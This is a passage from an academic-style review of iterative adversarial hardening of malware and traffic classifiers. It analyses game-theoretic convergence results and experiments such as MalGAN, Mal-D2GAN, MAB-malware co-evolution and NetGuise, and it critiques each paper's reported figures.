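The guarantee holds only if the loop stops by itself. It must eventually stop if there are finitely many feature vectors, and in their experiments it took between 5 and 20 rounds. Novo and Morla ended their loop after five rounds whatever the attack produced, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. A footnote in the paper warns that the defender also must not remove added samples or change their weight. This rules out "replace", "keep latest" and reweighting to restore the balance between the classes. The bound applies only to the malware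 in the training set, so it doesn't show how well the detector does on new files.

The hardest assumption to meet is the one about the attacker, that $O$ is the real attacker's answer and is unique. For many models of evasion, finding the best alteration is NP-hard, and a real attacker may find better alterations than the defender's search does. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen partly address this with a local search that improves one feature at a time and restarts from several random points. Their second bound counts errors and adds an allowance for cases where the search fails to find the best alteration, which happens with probability $p_L$. With 1,000 malicious samples, a failure rate of 1% and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 19 missed samples. The search must still solve the attacker's real problem, so this bound doesn't cover an attacker who can make changes the defender never considered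 either.

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen tested the loop on spam and handwritten digits, not on malware. On a small spam problem with 30 features, it did nearly as well as an exact method for minimising adversarial loss, and unlike the exact method it scaled to 2,000 features. Hardened classifiers kept almost the same accuracy however small the simulated attacker's penalty for making changes, and were never much worse on unaltered data. The researchers also used records of people trying to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. The people did far worse than the automated attacks. This gives the view some support, because a defender who has exhausted a strong automated attack may be well ahead of many human attackers.

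### Fictitious play and the double oracle method

Game theorists have studied procedures that look much like "keep all", and two of them come with proofs that they reach the value of the game. The older one is fictitious play, which the mathematician George W. Brown proposed in a 1949 report and published in 1951. As Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out, the players in Brown's version take turns, while most later work has them move at the same time. In the alternating version:

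1. One player makes any first choice.
2. The other player counts how often the opponent has made each choice so far, and picks the option that does best against those frequencies.
3. The first player does the same with the other's choices, and the two continue in turn.

In the earlier invented game, detector 1 misses 80% of samples 2 and 20% of samples 3, and detector 2 misses 10% of samples 2 and 50% of samples 3. Suppose the defender starts with detector 1.

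| Step | Defender picks | Attacker answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detector 1 | Samples 2 |
| 2 | Detector 2 | Samples 2 |
| 3 to 7 | Detector 2 | Samples 3 |
| 8 and 9 | Detector 1 | Samples 3 |
| 10 | Detector 1 | Either (a tie) |

After ten steps, the defender has picked detector 1 four times and detector 2 six times, which are the equilibrium proportions. If the attacker breaks the tie with samples 2, the attacker's picks are also in equilibrium, at three to seven. Both sides then face a miss rate of 38%, the value of the game. The proportions rarely match the equilibrium exactly, and they move away from it again if play continues. But Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that in every finite zero-sum game, the best result either side could get against the other's accumulated picks approaches the value. Her proof covers both alternating and simultaneous moves.

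The theorem covers accumulated play and doesn't guarantee anything about the latest pick. At step 10 the defender has just picked detector 1, and running only that detector from then on would miss 80% of samples 2. To get the 38%, the defender has to draw at random from all ten picks.

McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), developed the double oracle method for games too large to write out. Their example was a robot that must cross a building while an opponent hides sensors in it. With 100 possible sensor positions and two sensors, the opponent already has 4,950 options. An "oracle" here is any procedure that finds a best response to a given mixture of the opponent's options. The method goes as follows:

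1. Each side starts with one or a few options.
2. Solve the small game that contains only those options, which gives each side a mixed strategy.
3. Ask each side's oracle for the best response to the other's mixture, out of all the options in the full game.
4. Add these responses to the small game and return to step 2. Stop when neither response is new.

In the earlier table with three detectors and four batches, the method starts from detector 0 and the original malware and reaches a small game containing everything except samples 3. This game's value is 27.5%, and the defender runs detector 1 a quarter of the time and detector 2 otherwise. Samples 3 would get through 42.5% of the time against that mixture, so the attacker's oracle adds them. The full game's value lies between 27.5% and 42.5%, so the players could stop here with a known margin of error. With samples 3 included, the value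 is 38%, neither oracle finds anything better, and the method ends.

### How "keep all" differs from both

A defender who trains on every past batch roughly follows the defender's half of fictitious play. If the batches have equal size and weight, the defender is looking for the detector with the lowest average loss over everything the attacker has sent so far. Stopping when nothing new turns up also resembles the stopping rule of the double oracle method.

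The hardening loops omit the attacker's half of these methods, since the attack targets only the newest detector. In fictitious play, the attacker would look for samples that do best on average against all the detectors so far. In the double oracle method, the attacker would look for the best response to the defender's current mixture of detectors. The weighting also differs, because the double oracle method can give old options no weight once better ones appear, whereas "keep all" retains every batch at full weight.

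The loops also end with one detector, while both proofs concern mixtures of strategies. Robinson's theorem assumes that each side has finitely many options and always finds its best response. RAND's *An Extension of the Brown-Robinson Iterative Process for Finding the Value* covers some games with infinitely many options and continuous payoffs. But training a neural network doesn't reliably find the best detector, and the contest is only roughly zero-sum. Berger describes a three-by-three game by Lloyd Shapley that isn't zero-sum, in which how often the players choose each option never settles.

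The example game confines the defender to detectors 1 and 2, but in a hardening loop the defender trains a new detector each round, which could favour "keep all". If some single detector catches every permitted alteration, the defender does not need to mix, and the newest detector may well be the right choice. Neither theorem helps establish whether such a detector exists or whether five or ten rounds of training would find it, so the view has to be tested by experiment.

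### The full loop on three malware families

Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, report the most striking results for the view. They work with Windows programs and state the defender's goal as a bilevel problem, which is an optimisation with another one inside it:

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{*}(\theta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta^{*}(\theta) \in \arg\max_{\delta \in S(x)} L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

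Here $f_\theta$ is the detector, $D$ the training set and $S(x)$ the set of changes that leave program $x$ working. The main difference from the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues is that the attacker picks the change $\delta^{*}$ to maximise a separate objective, $L_{\text{atk}}$.

The algorithm approximates the problem by running rounds of "keep all", except that failed alterations don't enter the training set. Every attack starts from the original malicious training files, and the loop ends when an attack produces no new samples. Jurečková and colleagues call the procedure iterative best response, although only the defender responds to the whole history.

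The detector is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It uses the static features of EMBER, a public dataset for Windows malware detection. The attacker is always MAB-malware, an automated program that tries changes to a file, learns from the detector's outputs which ones tend to work, and then removes the changes it didn't need. It can add unused content, alter parts of the file's header and rewrite code without changing what the code does.

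Jurečková and colleagues trained separate detectors for three malware families, Mokes, Strab and DCRat, using 250 malicious and 250 benign samples for each. They chose these families because MAB-malware did well on them in earlier work. For each family, they compared three detectors: one without hardening, one hardened once and one from the full loop. They ran a new attack directly against each detector, using held-out test malware.

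| Family | No hardening | One hardening | Full loop | New adversarial samples in each listed round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% | 130, 139, 5, 4 |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% | 128, 118, 25, 99, 1 |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% | 155, 155, 155 |

The percentages are the reported evasion rates. For DCRat, one hardening had almost no effect and the full loop stopped the attack completely, as the view predicts. Accuracy on unaltered test files stayed at 100% for Mokes and rose from 98% to 100% for DCRat and from 90% to 98% for Strab. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, didn't fall either, so the growing surplus of malicious training samples doesn't seem to have caused more false alarms.

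The loop also raised the average number of detector queries per successful Strab sample from 31 without hardening to 80 after one hardening and 3,118 after the full loop.

### Small samples and uneven rounds

Jurečková and colleagues don't give the size of their test sets, but the percentages and query averages are consistent with 48 malicious test files for Mokes, 53 for Strab and 50 for DCRat. If those sizes are right, the final Strab figure of 1.89% represents one file, and the average of 3,118 queries comes from that file alone. The average also excludes every file on which the attack failed, so it rises as hardening removes the easy successes, even if the remaining files are no harder to attack than before.

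For Mokes, the results after one hardening and after the full loop differ by three files out of 48, which is too few to show that the later rounds helped. Zero misses in 48 files is also compatible with a real miss rate of several percent, since a detector that missed 6% of attacks would still miss none of 48 about one time in twenty. The later rounds reduced misses from 45 files to none for DCRat and from 24 to one for Strab, and both drops are far too large to be chance.

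The evasion rate may understate the misses on Strab. After the full loop, recall, the share of malware caught, was 0.96 over the original and altered test files together. That fits about three missed altered files, compared with one by the evasion rate. Recall after one hardening fits about 35 missed files, compared with 24 by the evasion rate. The improvement is large on either count.

The counts per round don't show an attacker steadily running out of options. The Strab attack fell to 25 new samples in the third listed round but recovered to 99 in the fourth, so a defender who took the drop as a sign of success would have quit too early. The DCRat attack produced 155 samples three times in a row, a full batch according to Jurečková and colleagues, and then collapsed with no earlier decline. They conclude that some families need a large and varied pool of samples before the detector becomes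 robust, but with one run per family, they can't distinguish this from luck in the training of the forest or in the attack's random choices.

The paper's text disagrees with its tables in several places. The text says new Mokes samples fell "from 130 to 5 and finally 0", but the table lists 130, 139, 5 and 4. It describes DCRat's evasion rate as increasing to 90% after one hardening, but the rate fell to 90% from 96%. It also gives a recall of 0.49, where the table gives 0.52. Finally, it says the attacker's success reaches zero by the fourth iteration for Mokes and the third for DCRat, but the table lists 4 and 155 new samples for those rounds. The table may omit a final, empty round, since its caption says the loop ends when no new samples appear.

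A bigger puzzle in the Mokes results is that the attack succeeded far more often in the loop than in the test. After being hardened once, the detector let through 3 of 48 test files, or 6.25%. In the loop, the attack on the detector at the same stage must have produced either 130 or 139 successful samples, depending on how the table numbers its rounds. At most 202 malicious files were available for training, so the attack succeeded on at least 64% of them. A detector should normally do better on malware it has trained on. Jurečková and colleagues don't explain the gap, and until someone does, the 6.25% is hard to rely on.

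### Whether the loop reached an equilibrium

Jurečková and colleagues claim that all three contests reached an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by switching. For the attacker, this means that no permitted change to the files would do noticeably better against the final detector. Their evidence is that MAB-malware found almost nothing within its query budget. They ran no second attack on the final detectors, so this shows only that one search failed. Other alterations may still succeed, including changes that MAB-malware can make but didn't try and changes it can't make at all.

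The retraining guarantee doesn't close this gap. The loop keeps every successful sample and stops when nothing new appears, as the proof requires. But MAB-malware makes random choices and may not find the best alteration, so $O$ is neither optimal nor unique. The guarantee is then only that the final forest resists the alterations MAB-malware found for the training files, which a forest that fits its training data closely would do almost by definition. The test on held-out files shows that this resistance extends to new files of the same family, which the proof can't show.

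For the defender, equilibrium would mean that no other detector does noticeably better. Jurečková and colleagues say Strab's remaining 1.89% marks the maximum robustness achievable with their features, data and type of detector. They compared only three ways of training, so a better forest could exist, and one missed file is too little evidence that the rate can't go lower.

*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* uses a similar loop for Android apps and warns that many iterations can overfit the detector to the attack it trains on and worsen its performance on unaltered files. The clean test results here are evidence against such a decline, but they don't show whether the forests learned to recognise malware under any disguise or only the traces that MAB-malware leaves.

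A stricter test for this kind of detector is the exact attack of Kantchelian and colleagues, which works on random forests and can restrict which features change. If it found no altered vector that passes as benign, then by the result of Pierazzi and colleagues, no working program with a corresponding change could pass either. If it did find one, that would not settle whether a working program could pass. The computation could also be very slow, as it was on Kantchelian and colleagues' own hardened trees.

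## The view that hardening cycles without settling

The loops in the previous section stopped when the attack no longer found new samples. On a more pessimistic view, many loops would never stop by themselves, because each new detector corrects for the latest attack partly by unlearning what the previous detector got right. Something like an earlier attack then works again, and the cycle repeats. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can happen with a simple kind of detector that trains only on the latest attack.

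### A linear game

The detector in the proof is linear. It multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and uses the sign of the total to choose the label, $y = +1$ or $y = -1$. These labels can stand for malicious and benign. Balcan and colleagues assume that each feature $x_i$ averages $\mu_i$ in the first class and $-\mu_i$ in the second, and that the features are independent within each class. The attacker can shift every feature of every sample, including benign ones, by at most $\varepsilon$.

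The defender minimises the objective of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; 1 - y\,w^{\top}(x+\delta))\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

The first term is zero for a sample whose score is on the correct side by at least 1, and grows steadily as that margin falls below 1. The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

In each round, the attacker picks the shift $\delta$ that maximises the current detector's loss, and the defender then picks the weights that minimise the objective on the shifted samples alone. Each side plays an exact best response to the other's last move. This is the "replace" rule, except that the benign samples change too.

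Under the paper's definition, a feature is non-robust when $|\mu_i| \le \varepsilon$. The attacker can then erase or reverse what the feature's average suggests about the label, so the feature is manipulable. The definition uses only averages, and an appendix shows how this can mislead. A feature counts as non-robust if its average is the same in both classes, even when the distributions differ so much that no shift makes them look alike. Conversely, a feature whose class averages are $2.1\varepsilon$ apart counts as robust, even if a shift makes the two classes almost indistinguishable.

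### Why a weight cannot keep its sign

The central theorem is about the weight on a manipulable feature. If the weight is positive in one round, it is zero or negative in the next, and if it is negative, it is zero or positive in the next. The proof has three steps:

1. Against a linear detector, the most damaging shift moves every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, so $\delta = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. This doesn't depend on $x$, so each class moves as a block.
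2. Suppose $w_i$ is positive. The malicious average of feature $i$ drops from $\mu_i$ to $\mu_i - \varepsilon$, which is zero or less because the feature is manipulable. The benign average rises to the opposite value. In the new training data, a high value therefore suggests a benign sample, if it suggests anything.
3. Suppose the next detector nevertheless gave this feature a positive weight. Setting that weight to zero would not raise the average loss on the new data, and it would lower the penalty. A positive weight therefore can't be optimal.

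Each round, every weight on a manipulable feature must move to zero or past it. The squared distance between one detector's weights and the next detector's is therefore at least the sum of the squared weights on those features. The series of detectors can settle only if these weights approach zero over the rounds.

### When the weights never die out

For the second half of the argument, Balcan and colleagues describe data on which the weights stay large. One feature matches the label with probability $p$, and the attacker can't reverse it. Many other features are each only weakly related to the label, with small averages $\mu_j$, but together they can predict it very well. The budget $\varepsilon$ is more than twice each $\mu_j$, so the attack can push each weak feature's average past zero and leave it further from zero than it started. The shifted features are about as useful for training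 as the originals, but they indicate the opposite label.

The simplified version of the condition is

$$p \;<\; 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\|\mu'\|} + \frac{\lambda}{2\|\mu'\|^2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\lambda}}\;\sigma_{\max}$$

where $\mu'$ lists the averages of the weak features and $\sigma_{\max}$, at least 1, is an upper limit on the features' standard deviations. When the condition holds, the weak features carry at least a fixed share of the total squared weight in every round. The total itself can't shrink to zero, so the detectors never settle.

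With enough weak features, the bracket becomes negligible, but the last term doesn't depend on their number. For $p = 0.7$ and $\sigma_{\max} = 1$, the condition requires $\lambda > 5.6$, a heavy penalty on large weights. The paper's experiment on synthetic data used 0.01. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the detectors may still fail to settle under a lighter penalty.

### The experiments

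The invented data had one feature that was right 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak ones, each with an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The attacker's budget was 0.02. Balcan and colleagues trained on 10,000 samples for 50 rounds. For comparison, they trained a second detector directly on the worst-case loss, by inserting the formula for $\delta$ into the objective so that the attack changes along with the weights. They also trained both kinds of linear detector to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using 8,000 images, 50 rounds and five gradient steps per round. These are the accuracies:

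| Test | Latest attack only | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Invented data, unaltered | 100% | 70% |
| Invented data, attacked | 0% | 70% |
| Digits, budget 64/255, round 10 | about 20% | about 80% |
| Digits, budget 96/255 | 0% | about 50% |
| Digits, budget 128/255 | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows are easy to explain. The sum of 2,000 weak features is almost always right, but shifting each feature by 0.02 makes it almost always wrong. The worst-case detector mostly ignores the weak features, so it scores 70% with or without an attack.

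On the invented data, the weights of the detector trained on the latest attack kept fluctuating from round to round. On the digits, the size of the change stayed around 0.3, almost three times the change in the comparison detector. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the right-hand side of the condition is negative for the invented data, even in the full version of the theorem, so no value of $p$ satisfies it. The weights fluctuated anyway, which suggests that the problem also occurs in cases the proof doesn't cover. The fluctuation was also less regular than in the theorem. If all the weak weights had reversed together, the detector would have mislabelled most unaltered samples in every other round. But at round 50 the weak weights had both signs, with larger values among the positive ones.

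### One feature under the three reuse rules

The theorem covers a defender who keeps nothing from earlier rounds. An invented example shows the effect of keeping earlier batches. A single feature is always $+1$ in malicious samples and $-1$ in benign ones, and the attacker can shift it by 2.4 in either class. Training simply sets the detector's weight to the average of label times feature over all stored batches, which are all the same size.

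The original batch averages 1. If the current weight is positive, the attacker pushes each class past the other, and the new batch averages $1 - 2.4 = -1.4$. If the weight is negative, the attacker pushes the other way, and the new batch averages $1 + 2.4 = 3.4$.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 1 | −1.4 | 3.4 | −1.4 | 3.4 | −1.4 | 3.4 | −1.4 |
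| Keep latest | 1 | −0.2 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Keep all | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | −0.2 | 0.31 | 0.1 |

Under "replace", the weight is the average of the latest batch, so it jumps between $-1.4$ and $3.4$ forever. Under "keep latest", the original batch counts for half, so the swings are smaller, between $(1 - 1.4)/2 = -0.2$ and $(1 + 3.4)/2 = 2.2$, but they don't fade.

Under "keep all", the first rounds look similar:

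- Round 1: $(1 - 1.4)/2 = -0.2$
- Round 2: $(1 - 1.4 + 3.4)/3 = 1$
- Round 3: $(3 - 1.4)/4 = 0.4$
- Round 4: $(1.6 - 1.4)/5 = 0.04$
- Round 5: $(0.2 - 1.4)/6 = -0.2$
- Round 6: $(-1.2 + 3.4)/7 \approx 0.31$

The sum in the numerator falls by 1.4 whenever it is positive and rises by 3.4 whenever it is negative, so it always stays between $-1.4$ and $3.4$. The number of batches keeps growing, so the weight shrinks towards zero. After 100 rounds, its absolute value is at most 0.034. The weight's sign still changes occasionally, much as the latest pick in fictitious play keeps changing while the accumulated record settles.

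A tiny weight on this feature helps only if the detector has a better feature to rely on, because with a single feature the label depends only on the sign. Suppose a second feature also has class averages of $+1$ and $-1$, but the attacker can shift it by only 0.4. Every attacked batch averages 0.6 on this second feature, and under "keep all" its weight settles near 0.6. The detector still fails in most of the early rounds, but from round 10 on it labels every attacked sample correctly. Under "replace" and "keep latest", the first feature outweighs the second in every round, and the attack always succeeds.

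Keeping every batch removes the detector's reliance on the manipulable feature. The feature indicates malware in some batches and benign software in others, so averaging over them leaves it with almost no weight. If the defender drops old batches, the detector learns only one of these associations at a time, and the feature's weight repeatedly changes sign.

Novo and Morla's results fit this only in part. Under "replace", their detectors missed nearly all unmodified malware from the second hardening on, which looks like a reversal. But under "keep latest" they still caught most of it, whereas the detector in the example misclassifies it every other round. A neural network, unlike a single weight, can treat both high and very low values as suspicious, so it has less need to unlearn one pattern to learn another.

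### Forgetting in neural networks

Neural networks can still lose what they learned earlier when nothing in training preserves it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This is weaker than the reversal in the theorem, because a network that has forgotten an attack hasn't necessarily learned the opposite.

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) hardened a network against one type of attack, then fine-tuned it on three more, one after another. They used small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The first type of attack limits the total size of the change to the image, the second (StAdv) distorts the image's geometry, the third limits the change to each pixel, and the fourth alters colours. The table gives the network's accuracy under each type of attack when each fine-tuning used only the newest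 type.

| After training on | Total change | Geometry | Per pixel | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% |
| then geometry | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% | 42.0% |
| then per pixel | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% | 63.5% |
| then colour | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% |

Accuracy under geometric attacks rose from 2.1% to 54.5% and then fell to 3.9%, so almost all of the gain was lost. These tests used strong multi-step attacks made afresh against each network, so the weak-attack problem in Novo and Morla's experiment is much less of a concern here. Resistance to the first attack returned in the third stage, although no samples of that type had been added back to the training set. Training against per-pixel changes evidently also helps against changes limited in total size. Similarly, Novo and Morla's later detectors regained some of their ability to catch samples 1.

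Replaying old attacks prevented most of the loss of accuracy. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on whichever known attack did the most damage to each image, final accuracy under geometric attacks was 57.5%. Training for the last stage took 8.45 hours this way, compared with 3.11 hours on the newest attack alone. They also tried a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's outputs, which slowed the loss of accuracy but didn't stop it. With the penalty but no replay, accuracy under geometric attacks fell from 61.5% to 47.3% in the third stage and to 25.8% in the fourth.

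A pilot study in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) found the same pattern with a different kind of network and three other attacks. The paper's remedy gives each new attack its own small routing layer, which selects among shared components. A separate network learns to choose among these layers using stored averages and spreads of past data, so the defender need not keep the old samples. After a sequence of seven attacks on a large image dataset, accuracy was 60.7% to 64.1%, depending on the attack. A rival method that stores past samples got 54.8% to 57.7%, so a defender evidently doesn't need a growing training set to remember earlier attacks.

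The evidence on malware is thinner and mostly concerns ordinary malware that changes over time. *MADAR* (2025) reports that Windows malware detectors lose the ability to recognise older families when they receive only each month's new samples. An attacker could then bring back forgotten malware, perhaps with slight modifications, which the paper calls a "retrograde malware attack". *ADAPT* (2025) reports mixed results for Android. On the Drebin dataset, after their last monthly retraining, boosted trees and a neural network both did worse on the first year of test data than their earlier versions. On a second dataset, APIGraph, the final neural network did better than its earlier versions.

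A detector can forget an attack even after a short gap, at least in one setting. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) presents six attacks to a network intrusion detector in sequence, then repeats them in the same or reverse order. Without countermeasures, accuracy dropped when an earlier attack returned, and the drop was about the same whether the detector had last seen that attack recently or long before.

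These experiments show that an attacker could benefit from returning to old material, but the attacks in all of them followed a fixed schedule or the calendar. A cycle also requires the attacker to choose to return because the new detector allows it, which happens in Balcan and colleagues' game but not in these experiments.

### How far the theorem reaches

Supporters of adversarial training can reasonably reply that the theorem describes a defender who refits the detector completely to the latest attack, while standard adversarial training takes one small step, renews the attack and takes another. Balcan and colleagues' own digit experiment supports this reply. With one gradient step per round, training on the latest attack was about as robust as training on the worst-case loss. Compared with one step, two steps per round lowered its accuracy under attack by about 10 points, and three lowered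 it by almost 20. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of exact best responses may not hold in practice.

The effect of small steps can also be seen in neural networks. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, saved an image classifier after several successive passes through the training data and tested whether samples made against one version also fooled a later one. Every score was above 0.93, where 1 means the samples worked equally well on both versions. If the classifier had reversed itself between passes, the old samples would have stopped working. The exception is the start of training, when the parameters still change drastically.

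Some theorems point in the opposite direction from Balcan and colleagues' result. *Minimax optimization with smooth algorithmic adversaries* gives training methods that provably make steady progress and can't get stuck in a cycle if the attacker follows a known, suitably smooth procedure, such as an ordinary multi-step gradient attack. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who switches to another procedure. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that, for data with a particular structure, adversarial training leads a neural network to robust features.

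Hardening in separate rounds resembles Balcan and colleagues' setting more closely than standard adversarial training does, because the defender often trains each detector to completion and detectors can change a great deal between rounds, as Novo and Morla's did. The theorem is therefore a reasonable warning for a malware defender who retrains in rounds and discards old samples.

Malware also differs from the game because the attacker usually can't alter benign software. Suppose only the malicious class moves in the one-feature example. A shift of 2.4 still takes it from $+1$ past the benign class at $-1$, and "replace" then gives weights of 1, $-0.2$, 2.2, $-0.2$ and so on. But a shift of 1.5 leaves the malicious class at $-0.5$, above the benign class, so the weight stays positive at $(-0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.25$. This attacker has to cover the whole gap between the class averages, while the attacker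 in the theorem has to cover only half of it, so fewer features would be manipulable in this stricter sense.

Memory has limits of its own. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers that refit after every attack to all samples so far, as under "keep all". They measured robustness by the margin, the smallest distance between an original training sample and the boundary between the two labels. Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin any linear classifier could have and $d$ the number of features. In the worst case, the refitted classifier can still have a margin of at most $m$ after

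$$\frac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(\frac{c\,(d-1)\,m^2}{(\gamma+m)^2}\right)$$

rounds, where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is no larger than the attacker's budget. With many features, the boundary can tilt in an enormous number of directions, and each attack rules out only a few of them. The result assumes a training method that may return any boundary that fits the stored samples, including the worst one, so a sensible method should do better.

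Charles and colleagues also show that taking gradient steps on fresh attacks avoids the problem. The number of steps needed to reach a margin as large as the attacker's budget $\alpha$ then grows only as a power of $1/(\gamma - \alpha)$. Both results require $\alpha$ to be smaller than $\gamma$, so that some linear classifier withstands every permitted attack on the training samples. Balcan and colleagues don't assume this. In their invented data, the only feature that survives the attack is wrong 30% of the time, and no amount of training, whatever the step size, can make a linear detector both accurate and robust.

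## The view that whoever responds last wins

On a third view, repeated hardening has no settled outcome, and the result at any moment depends on who moved last. An attacker who can study a fixed detector will find samples that it misses, and a defender who has those samples can train a detector that catches them. Novo and Morla's first round fits this view well. Hardening stopped nearly all the altered flows, and the next attack got most of its flows through again. Under "keep all", the pattern no longer held from round 3 on, though perhaps only because their attack was weak.

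### Ten alternations with MalGAN

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Hu and Tan (2017), whose paper *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* describes an attack called MalGAN. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that train against each other. In MalGAN, one network, the generator, takes a malware feature vector and random numbers and chooses features to add. The other learns to imitate the detector from the labels the detector assigns, which gives the generator a gradient to follow. The attacker has to know which features the detector uses but nothing else about how it works.

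Hu and Tan used 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware, and 160 yes-or-no features that record which system functions a program calls. The generator could add features but not remove any. Before hardening, a random forest missed 4.6% of unaltered test malware and 99.8% of the altered versions.

Hu and Tan then retrained the forest on altered samples, and it missed none of them. When they retrained the generator against the new forest, the miss rate went back to 100%. This took at most one epoch (one pass through the training data), compared with about 40 for the first training. They alternated the two steps ten times and report the same result every time. They concluded that detectors based on machine learning "can hardly work" in this situation.

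That conclusion is too strong for the experiment. Hu and Tan altered feature vectors, not programs, so their miss rates are an upper limit for working malware. They also don't state whether the forest kept samples from earlier rounds. If it trained only on the latest ones, the generator may have alternated between a few old tricks, as the weight did in the one-feature example, instead of finding ten new ones. A cross-round table would have shown which happened.

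### The same test with five detectors

Hoang, Pham and Bui (2025), in *Mal-D2GAN*, ran a similar test with five kinds of detector and three generators. The generators were MalGAN, its later variant Mal-LSGAN, and their own Mal-D2GAN, which trains against an additional network that learns to separate generated malware from benign samples. They used 20,000 samples, 70% of them malware, again with 160 features for system functions.

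After hardening, all five detectors caught every sample from all three generators. Hoang and colleagues then retrained the generators. These are the resulting miss rates:

| Hardened detector | Mal-D2GAN | Mal-LSGAN | MalGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 0% | 83.0% |
| Decision tree | 99.1% | 79.9% | 63.1% |
| AdaBoost (boosted trees) | 100% | 85.6% | 79.3% |
| Gradient boosting | 100% | 0% | 56.4% |
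| Nearest neighbours | 85.3% | 88.9% | 12.7% |

The paper reports that the new Mal-D2GAN samples "remain undetected" by all five detectors, but its table shows that the nearest-neighbour detector, which compares each sample with the most similar training samples, caught 14.7% of them. The results for Mal-LSGAN and MalGAN are a bigger problem for the view that whoever responds last wins. The attacker moved last in every test, yet two detectors still caught every sample from the retrained Mal-LSGAN, and MalGAN fell far short of the 100% evasion that Hu and Tan reported.

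One possible reason is that the generators didn't train long enough. Hoang and colleagues gave them 20 epochs at first and 5 for retraining, while Hu and Tan allowed up to 100. Against the random forest, MalGAN did better after hardening than before (83.0% versus about 68%), as one would expect if the generator was still learning. The two zeros for Mal-LSGAN could also be failed training runs. If so, they show only that a hurried or badly executed response can fail, and a patient attacker could try again.

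### Four rounds against a traffic classifier

All-or-nothing results like these leave open whether the last mover's advantage shrinks over the rounds. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) measured this in *NetGuise*, but for censorship rather than malware detection. The defender is a censor whose classifier identifies the application behind an encrypted connection from its first 30 packets. The evader tries to disguise traffic from a blocked application as traffic from one particular permitted application, for example internet calls as video streaming. The evader's system, NetGuise, can only pad and delay packets, adding at most 30% more data and 50% more time.

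The experiment used recorded traffic from a virtual private network, and each round went as follows:

1. The evader trains a new generator from scratch against a stand-in classifier and uses it to alter the test flows.
2. Wu and colleagues measure targeted evasion, the share of altered flows that the censor's classifier assigns to the chosen permitted application.
3. The censor labels the altered flows with their true application, mixes them in equal amounts with the original training data, and trains a new classifier from scratch.

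Under the "keep latest" rule, the censor uses only the latest round's altered flows. The training set stays the same size from the first hardening on, so the later changes can't be due to a growing dataset. The evader always moves last, and the table gives targeted evasion for NetGuise and three earlier methods.

| Method | No hardening | 1 hardening | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetGuise | 82.4% | 62.8% | 52.4% | 46.8% | 43.5% |
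| PANTS-BB | 61.5% | 32.8% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 17.8% |
| Amoeba | 60.1% | 28.5% | 20.8% | 17.2% | 15.8% |
| BAP | 18.4% | 8.2% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

Against NetGuise, the censor gained 19.6 points in the first round, then 10.4, 5.6 and 3.3. Each gain was a little over half of the one before. If that continued, evasion would level off at about 39%, although four numbers from one experiment are weak evidence for a trend. The evader kept a large advantage from moving last, but it was roughly half of what it had been. If the simplest version of the view were right, every retrained generator would have got back to around 82% evasion.

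The 43.5% is probably too high as an estimate for real use, because the generator had access to all 30 packets before altering the first, a condition Wu and colleagues treat as an upper limit. When the generator had to alter each packet as it arrived, average evasion without hardening was only 33.2% on this dataset and 5.6% on mobile traffic, but they didn't run the rounds under that condition. The figure could also be too low, because each new classifier trained on altered versions of the same test flows that the next generator would alter, which helped the censor. With fresh flows, evasion might have been higher. "Keep all" might have lowered evasion further, but Wu and colleagues tested only one reuse rule.

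The censor can also respond by reading more packets. Reading 50 instead of 30 cut evasion against the original classifier from 82.4% to 43.6%, about as much as four rounds of retraining did, and reading 100 cut it to 26.1%. Accuracy on unaltered traffic stayed high. But NetGuise still altered only the first 30 packets, so the censor moved last in this test.

### Turn length and exposure

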